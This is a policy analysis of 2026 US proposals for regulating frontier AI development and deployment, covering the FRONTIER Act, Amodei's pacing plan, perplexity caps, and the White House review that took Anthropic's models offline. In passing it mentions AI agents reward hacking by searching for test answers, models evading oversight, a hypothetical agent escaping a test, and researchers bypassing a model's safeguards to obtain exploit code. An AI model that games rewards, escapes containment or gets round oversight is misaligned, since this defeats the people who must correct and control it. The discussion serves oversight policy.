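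The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Transparency also gives officials information they would otherwise have to get from a leak or a lawsuit. But California's law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A company therefore breaks that part of the law if it exceeds a strict limit it set for itself, but not if it sets a lax limit and keeps to it.

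### Development for Washington, use for the states

The House draft would have made many of the same duties federal. It would have required large developers to publish frameworks covering the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers would also have had to report critical incidents within 15 days and give licensed private auditors access to their records, staff and systems every six months.

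These duties leave a gap for models that stay inside the company. A developer must publish a report on a model only before or when it deploys that model, which the draft defines as making it available to a third party. The draft sets up a confidential channel for reports on internal use but, unlike California's law, gives no schedule for them. The public might therefore never hear about a model that a company used for a year to build its successor. The auditors should find out about the model but could not stop the company from using it.

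In return for the federal duties, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They would keep their general laws and their rules on deployed models. A state could still forbid employers to use a biased hiring program, for example, but it could not require the company that built the program to document its training data.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Representative Lori Trahan's office that lists some of the laws affected, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. The document says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the draft itself does not distinguish this from preempting them. State attorneys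 general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal rules.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a ceiling. Londono (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law should set a single national standard because experience with other digital technologies has shown that differing state rules are costly and confusing.

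A single standard makes sense where federal duties replace state ones, but the draft would block state laws on the development of "any artificial intelligence model". Its federal duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with more than $50 million in revenue. No state could set safety rules for training a smaller model on the genetics of viruses, for example, and the draft sets none.

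The timing is also awkward, because the ban on state laws appears to start on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Since these provisions all expire after three years, the main federal duties might apply for only two.

This is still a better offer for states than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the administration's allies in Congress proposed in 2025. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A shorter ban with audits is more likely to attract Democrats, as Trahan's support shows.

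### Amodei's plan to slow down

The chief executive of Anthropic wants much stronger powers over development. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

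1. A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run, internal use or a commercial release that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
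4. A model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei suggests an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to work on the next one until between 30 April and 30 May. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems in the model before it could pass them on to its successor.

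The company's researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime, so development would slow down without stopping. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates the delay if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. AI research would be fully automated about two months later than without the rule, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and they depend on an uncertain estimate of how much AI already speeds up research.

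The actual delay could be shorter, because Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company might avoid the wait by making a series of improvements, each too small to count as significant. An agency could close much of that loophole by measuring each new model against the last one that had completed the wait.

Patel would also require companies to release a model publicly for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Millions of users would probably find faults that a few evaluators missed, and the public would see how capable the models had become. But the rule would push companies to release models they might have good reason to hold back. Amodei's version is safer for a model that can help people make weapons.

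The power to block training is the most far-reaching part of the plan. Amodei wants a well-defined process for using it, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but doubts that officials can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. The House draft, for example, would treat a model as adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and auditors would have to judge this without reliable figures for either.

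Stanton reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version of the wait and moved its next training run from November to January. Lifland estimates that the shorter wait, if it stayed in force, would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, while postponing that single training run would delay them by only a few days. Amodei says voluntary measures aren't enough, because a single company that refuses to take part could put the public at risk.

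He also opposes using a federal law to weaken other controls. He thinks it should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with every AI rule.

### A limit on capability

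OpenAI's leaders have suggested limiting how capable models become, as well as controlling how companies build them. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards worked before it passed each limit. They argued that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods and human capabilities improved.

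Such a limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before, and a lower score means better prediction. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is its inverse, 4, the same as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time.

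Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses on internal code that the company kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. By the time it had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

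Perplexity has some advantages over compute as the basis for a limit. It measures what training achieved, so a company that found a more efficient method would not escape the limit. It also changes fairly smoothly, which would let a company anticipate when it was going to reach the limit.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures on 4 December and criticised the idea. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may not mean the same as 0.8 at another. An agency could fix much of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text. It would also have to score the models per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

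His other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A cap on perplexity would have treated them the same. Kaplan also warns that companies under such a cap would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards can learn to get them by cheating, as OpenAI's agents did when they searched for a test's answers.

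Perplexity could still be one of several measures, alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but it shouldn't set a legal limit by itself. The proposal also lacks an enforcer. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, while Kaplan's reply calls for evaluators inside the companies. Under a purely voluntary agreement, each company would judge its own work and gain an advantage by judging it leniently.

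### The case against regulating development

The first objection is that rules on development delay useful products before anyone has shown them to be harmful. In his own essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, delaying it by even a few months could lead to many deaths.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Reporting an accident or protecting a file from thieves causes almost no delay, and a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford auditors. A waiting period or a ban on a training run does slow development, and an agency should have to show why the danger justifies it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Lifland, however, supports the risk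 assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks the plan as a whole is too weak.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against slowing down. American rules don't bind Chinese developers, who could catch up while American companies waited. Amodei would respond by blocking exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft of models. If those measures work, they might preserve enough of a lead to allow some delay. Amodei rejects a general pause, such as the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

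Lifland instead concludes from the same problem that the United States should pause and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead. If he is right about the time needed, no domestic agency could solve the problem by itself. But the China argument doesn't count against every rule on development. A duty to protect models from theft helps the United States keep its lead, because a rival that can copy a finished model doesn't need to develop its own.

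Researchers who share their work worry about losing open models, which let universities study systems they could never afford to train. During the debate over SB 1047, critics said developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for what others did with modified copies. The House draft would not ban open models, because its security provision covers only "nonpublic" models, and most academic groups would fall below its revenue test. But a dangerous model cannot be recalled once it is published, so a regulator would need to examine the largest models before developers release them.

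Restricting published research would be much harder to defend in court than regulating training. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal licensing rule that prevented him from freely publishing an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed that his software was a form of speech, although the case set no binding national precedent. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters. They expect courts to allow a well-designed approval system for models. But a government that wanted to keep research papers secret would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

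Mark and Scher see slow rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to an approval system. That is another reason for Congress to write the simplest duties, such as securing models and reporting incidents, directly into the statute.

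## Regulating deployment

Approval before release would require a developer to show officials that a model is acceptably safe before anyone outside the company could use it. California's SB 53 requires much less, since a developer must publish a report when it releases a model but doesn't need anyone's approval. Amodei's plan goes further than approval before release, because it would also let the government block training and internal use.

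Supporters of approval often cite the precedent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new medicines before they are sold. Some parts of its system would suit AI better than others.

### How drug approval works

Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts the two disasters that led to the FDA's drug-approval system. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. No law had required its maker to test it for safety. Congress began requiring safety tests in 1938, but a company could still start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days.

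In 1960 Frances Kelsey, in her first month as an FDA reviewer, received an application to sell thalidomide, a popular sleeping pill in Germany. She refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate, despite dozens of visits from the company. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. Until then, they could sell a drug if the FDA did not object.

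The maker therefore has the burden of proof. The FDA doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous, and a drug with unclear evidence stays off the market. Companies gather the evidence in stages, starting with animals, then a few dozen people, then a few hundred, and finally as many as several thousand. If something goes wrong early, few people have taken the drug.

Trials still miss rare side effects, so companies must report problems after sales begin, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and took it off the market in 2004, after a further trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

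In its 2024 study of the FDA, the AI Now Institute attributes the agency's strength to its control over entry to the market. A company that can't sell a product until officials approve it has a strong reason to answer their questions, whereas the largest technology firms can treat fines as a business expense. Meta, for example, internally compared the fines it was likely to face with its income from scam advertisements. The FDA can also turn back suspect imports and ban people from the industry for falsifying trial records.

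Mark and Scher describe three points at which an AI agency could require approval: before a developer trains a model, before it gives outside customers access to the model on its own servers, and before it publishes the model's weights (the file of parameters). Only the last two concern deployment, and the agency should decide on them separately because publishing the weights is irreversible.

### Where AI models differ from drugs

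A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome that researchers choose in advance, such as the number of patients alive after five years. There is no agreed endpoint for a general-purpose model. Officials could test for particular failures, but even if *n* independent tests produce none, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers to a million test prompts could still have a failure rate as high as three in a million. At that rate, a chatbot receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day, as ChatGPT did in 2025, would give 7,500 dangerous answers daily. This estimate assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what people ask, but someone trying to misuse a model will look for wordings that the testers missed.

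The number of possible uses makes deployment harder to regulate. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions, and doctors who prescribe it for other conditions have training and know the patient. A member of the public can use a chatbot for anything without consulting anyone.

Unlike drugs, models also change after release. Developers retrain them, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. Requiring approval for every change would delay safety fixes. Since 2022 the FDA has partly solved this problem for medical devices by letting a maker submit a plan for future changes along with the device and then make those changes without applying again. An AI agency could do the same for routine updates and still review a change that gives a model the ability to control a computer.

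Javorsky asks how anyone could recall "bytes" when something goes wrong. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, much faster than a manufacturer can clear a drug from pharmacies and homes, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Before approving publication, officials would therefore have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because people who download it might remove them.

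Javorsky admits that open models would be nearly impossible to regulate, but thinks this matters less because only a handful of companies can afford to build the largest systems. But some of those companies are Chinese, and an American agency couldn't stop them from publishing their models' weights.

An approval law would also need to define the market. AI Now points out that if building an AI system for internal use counts as taking part in the market, Walmart is an AI company. A compute threshold would exclude most such firms.

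Drug approval has been expensive too. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold. Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, thinks regulators' growing caution is a key reason, because officials face political trouble if they misjudge a drug. Approval can't explain the whole decline, since researchers probably found many of the easier drugs first. A standard FDA review also takes about ten months, and a frontier model may be out of date by then.

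### Free speech and the need for a statute

A law that forbids speech before it happens is a prior restraint, and American courts distrust such laws more than punishment after the speech. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, in which the government suppresses particular information such as a research paper, from administrative ones, which are permit systems with set procedures. Courts accept the administrative kind more readily. Mark and Scher classify limits on publishing a model or offering it to customers as administrative, if the First Amendment applies to models at all.

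The First Amendment may not protect model weights, though the question is unsettled. Mark and Scher read the appeals court in the Bernstein encryption case as excluding object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, from protection because it instructs a computer instead of communicating with people. A model's weights are at least as unreadable to people as object code.

If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a drug-style approval system would face constitutional problems. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be reviewed before they were shown only if the censors decided quickly, went promptly to court to uphold a ban, and proved there that the film was unprotected. Drug law instead requires the maker to prove that its drug is safe and effective. Courts have since been more lenient about permits that don't depend on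 the content of speech, so an agency that judged a model's ability to break into computers would have a much stronger legal case than one that judged the political content of its output.

An approval system would also need a clear statute. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Control over the release of frontier models would almost certainly qualify. AI Now concludes that Congress would have to grant the power explicitly, as do Mark and Scher. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration exercised something close to this power without a new law.

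### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Hospitals and banks can use such a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, while criminals can use it to find ways in. If defenders get the model first, they have time to repair their systems before attackers can use it.

President Trump's executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a voluntary process based on this idea:

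1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

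An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected it because he thought the delay would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The final order doesn't specify what happens if testers are still worried when the 30 days run out. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could presumably go ahead, as drug companies could between 1938 and 1962.

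Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order's 30 days run until the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves, and it doesn't define a trusted partner.

### Anthropic's models go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work, much as some medicines are available only on prescription.

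Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter with an export control directive ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

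Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration wanted the model off the market altogether and knew the order would achieve this. Officials had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One of them had told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

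The immediate cause was a report from Amazon. Its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

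Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, removing Fable denied attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere. The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

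### OpenAI's limited release

As OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

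The preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on 26 June with around 20 companies. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack without human help. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not government approval of each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that this sort of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

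This is a serious objection to a very small preview. A delay improves security only if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software, and 20 companies run a tiny fraction of that software.

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and said his company had made many changes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

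Officials publicly disagreed about whether the government had approved the release of AI models. When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 8 July 2026). But a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit its release, but it had just seen the government take its main rival's best models off the market.

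### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to turn the voluntary process into a detailed framework. They met the deadline at the start of August but did not publish the framework. The order had classified the hacking tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official said the government did not have to share something widely just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

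The public knows about the framework through people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither. During the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in high-security storage, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of government would take part, with no single office in charge. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

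The framework excludes open models. This may have been politically necessary, but it makes little sense as security policy. A review is most valuable for open models because their release can't be undone, whereas the government has shown that it can get a closed model switched off in an evening.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that companies could not photograph or scan the final document, so even those that saw it are working from memory. One source summed up the document's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Smaller developers know even less. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry couldn't find out which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review without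 knowing its terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the government to publish the framework.

In September the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. By early November the administration was declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

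Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and foreign governments could learn what worries the NSA. But publishing the procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it, would not help an attacker.

### Licensing without a law

Critics on the left and right described the result in nearly the same terms. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, and blamed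 the government for not hiring experts beforehand.

They disagree about what should replace it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be one version. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, opposes compulsory approval because a government could withhold approval to extract political concessions. It prefers CAISI's voluntary tests.

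Anthropic is closer to the first position. On the night it shut down its models, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

The administration's best defence is that it faced an urgent problem. Models had suddenly become much better at hacking, Congress had passed nothing, and an ordinary federal rule would have taken more than a year. Officials reviewed both models in under three weeks, compared with ten months for a typical drug, and both companies made changes. This suggests that short reviews are feasible when a developer's engineers work alongside the testers.

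There is almost no public evidence that the restrictions prevented an attack. Neither company had a published standard to meet, and the main export control statute exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on public comment and court review. The lack of a standard also made the government's motives hard to judge, since the government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. A statute could have let the government act just as quickly while requiring officials to give their reasons and defend them before a judge.

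### Four cases, three targets

State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein complain in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that the media call all these bills "AI legislation", although they deal with problems as different as deepfakes and rogue systems. The table shows how rules on outputs, development and deployment apply to the same four problems.

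| Case | Rules on outputs and uses | Rules on development | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot harms a teenager | Fines and compensation, usually years later. Little cost to other developers. | Could restrict training that rewards flattery, before any harm. Might make the model less useful. | Could find some dangers in advance. Delays the model for everyone. |
| A thief steals a model before release | Punishes later crimes, if police can identify the culprit. Almost no cost to developers. | Requires good security before the theft. Costs money and slows research. | No effect, because the theft comes before the review. |
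| Other people remove an open model's safeguards | Punishes people who misuse the altered model, after the harm. Little cost to the developer. | Could keep dangerous material out of the training data. May weaken legitimate research. | Last chance to stop publication. Researchers may lose a useful model. |
| An agent causes damage while used only inside its developer | The victim can sue afterwards, but may struggle to prove who was responsible. | Requires containment, monitoring and quick reporting. Slows some experiments. | No effect, because the company has not asked to release anything. |

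The first case is the hardest for an approval system. A conversation that harms a teenager may develop over months, and a reviewer with 30 days can't observe that. Staged release would help more than a longer review. A developer could offer a new companion chatbot to a few thousand adults, report what happened, and only then open it to teenagers. Courts would still have to deal with the harms staged release missed.

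Approval is most useful for open models, because the other two kinds of rule either take effect after the weights have spread or depend on guessing what the model will be able to do. But the White House framework leaves out this case.

Theft and accidents inside a company require rules on development. Axios reports that existing state laws don't cover what happened in the Hugging Face breach, and that the White House framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI wants mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents, and more information about how companies use their models internally.

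Each approach misses at least one of the four cases, so a complete system would have to combine them, and the officials running each part would have to share information. Suppose an agent escapes from a test while its developer is still using it internally, and the developer reports the escape within a day. When the company later applies to release the model, reviewers already know about the escape and can test whether the fix works. They might approve access through the company's servers but not the publication of the model's weights. If doctors and parents then report that the chatbot is encouraging self-harm, the agency can reopen its approval while the families go to court.

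Congress would have to give someone the authority to do each of these things, set a deadline for the review, and decide what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. It could let developers deploy most models at that point, as it let companies sell new drugs before 1962. But developers should have to wait for a decision before releasing a model's weights publicly, because nobody can recall them afterward.

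## Forms a federal AI regulator could take

Most proposals for a federal AI regulator would make it an office in an existing department, a new cabinet department, a commission, or an industry-funded body that a government agency supervises. The table compares an example of each. The last column describes FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, because supporters of an industry-funded AI body have used it as a model.

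| | Office in the Commerce Department (FRONTIER Act, July text) | Cabinet department (Sanders–Casar bill) | Commission (Sunstein's outline) | Industry-funded body (FINRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it | An under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | A cabinet secretary, with an expert advisory board | Five members, one of them the chair | A private board, under the SEC's supervision |
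| Whom it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest | Developers of systems trained on 10^25 operations or more | "AI companies", not yet defined | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public |
| What it can order | Disclosure and audits. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model. | A pause, then approval before release | Reports, binding rules and emergency measures, perhaps licences | Inspections, suspension and expulsion |
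| Penalties | Usually up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" | Civil penalties, amount open | Fines and loss of the right to trade |
| Who pays | Developers pay for audits and a registry, Congress for the rest | The sponsors' summary names no source | Perhaps AI companies | Member firms |
| State law | Displaced on three subjects | The sponsors' summary does not mention it | Sunstein does not discuss it | States can still pursue fraud |

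Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and can change the details.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and includes a second Republican, Erin Houchin, among its cosponsors.

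The June draft would have given the main role to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, under a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI and gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for creating this post only through one line in its definitions. Another bill, H.R. 9363, would give a testing centre in NIST a statutory basis, according to a June text from the House Science Committee (2026). If both bills passed, one part of the Commerce Department would write the rules and another would test models.

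The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The act measures revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report when it releases a model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
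| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly auditor, register, and regularly report the risks of using its models internally |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessments |

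This fixes two faults of the June draft. Every company above the compute threshold now has some duties, whatever its revenue, and large developers must report on internal use every three months unless they agree on a different schedule with the under secretary. But a company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers depend on revenue as well as spending. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though training keeps getting more efficient.

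The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. If strict enough, these could improve on California's SB 53, which lets each company decide how much risk to accept. The 180-day deadline for issuing them is very short for a new official with no staff, who would also have to issue rules by then on licensing the auditors and on which changes to a model count as substantial.

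### How the private auditors would work

An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety measures. Hadfield and Clark's plan for regulatory markets, in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators, works in a similar way. Under the FRONTIER Act the process would run as follows:

1. An applicant gives the under secretary a plan for testing a developer's safety measures. To get a licence, it must show that the plan is adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry.
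2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, listing any failures and how to correct them.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
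5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary its response and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Having IVOs report to the government and the client at the same time is a valuable safeguard, because the client can't first negotiate a softer version. But the developer still chooses its IVO. Very few companies have spent $10 billion on AI development in three years, so losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income. The under secretary could counter this pressure by revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, but that threat works only if somebody discovers the failure. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having the under secretary assign IVOs to developers and pay them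 from a common fund.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, because one missed fault could bring claims for billions of dollars. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so a cap on damages would be a better compromise.

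The bill keeps the June draft's test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected loss of $10 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $11 billion. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if the benefits went mostly to the developer's customers and the damage fell on everyone. A cap on the probability of catastrophe would avoid this result, though auditors would find that probability just as hard to estimate.

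The first assessments could also take a long time to arrive. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. Developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed. If that licence came at the end of November 2027, the first report might not arrive until May 2029.

### Emergency orders

Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary, not the under secretary, could suspend a model's development, internal use or release, but only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

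The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before that, the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Once served with the order, the company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of justifying the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings for each renewal.

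A company that broke an order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. That maximum is about twice the average daily revenue of a company that only just qualifies as very large, but only about 7% of daily revenue for one with annual revenue of $50 billion. The richest developers would probably be deterred more by the prison term of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order.

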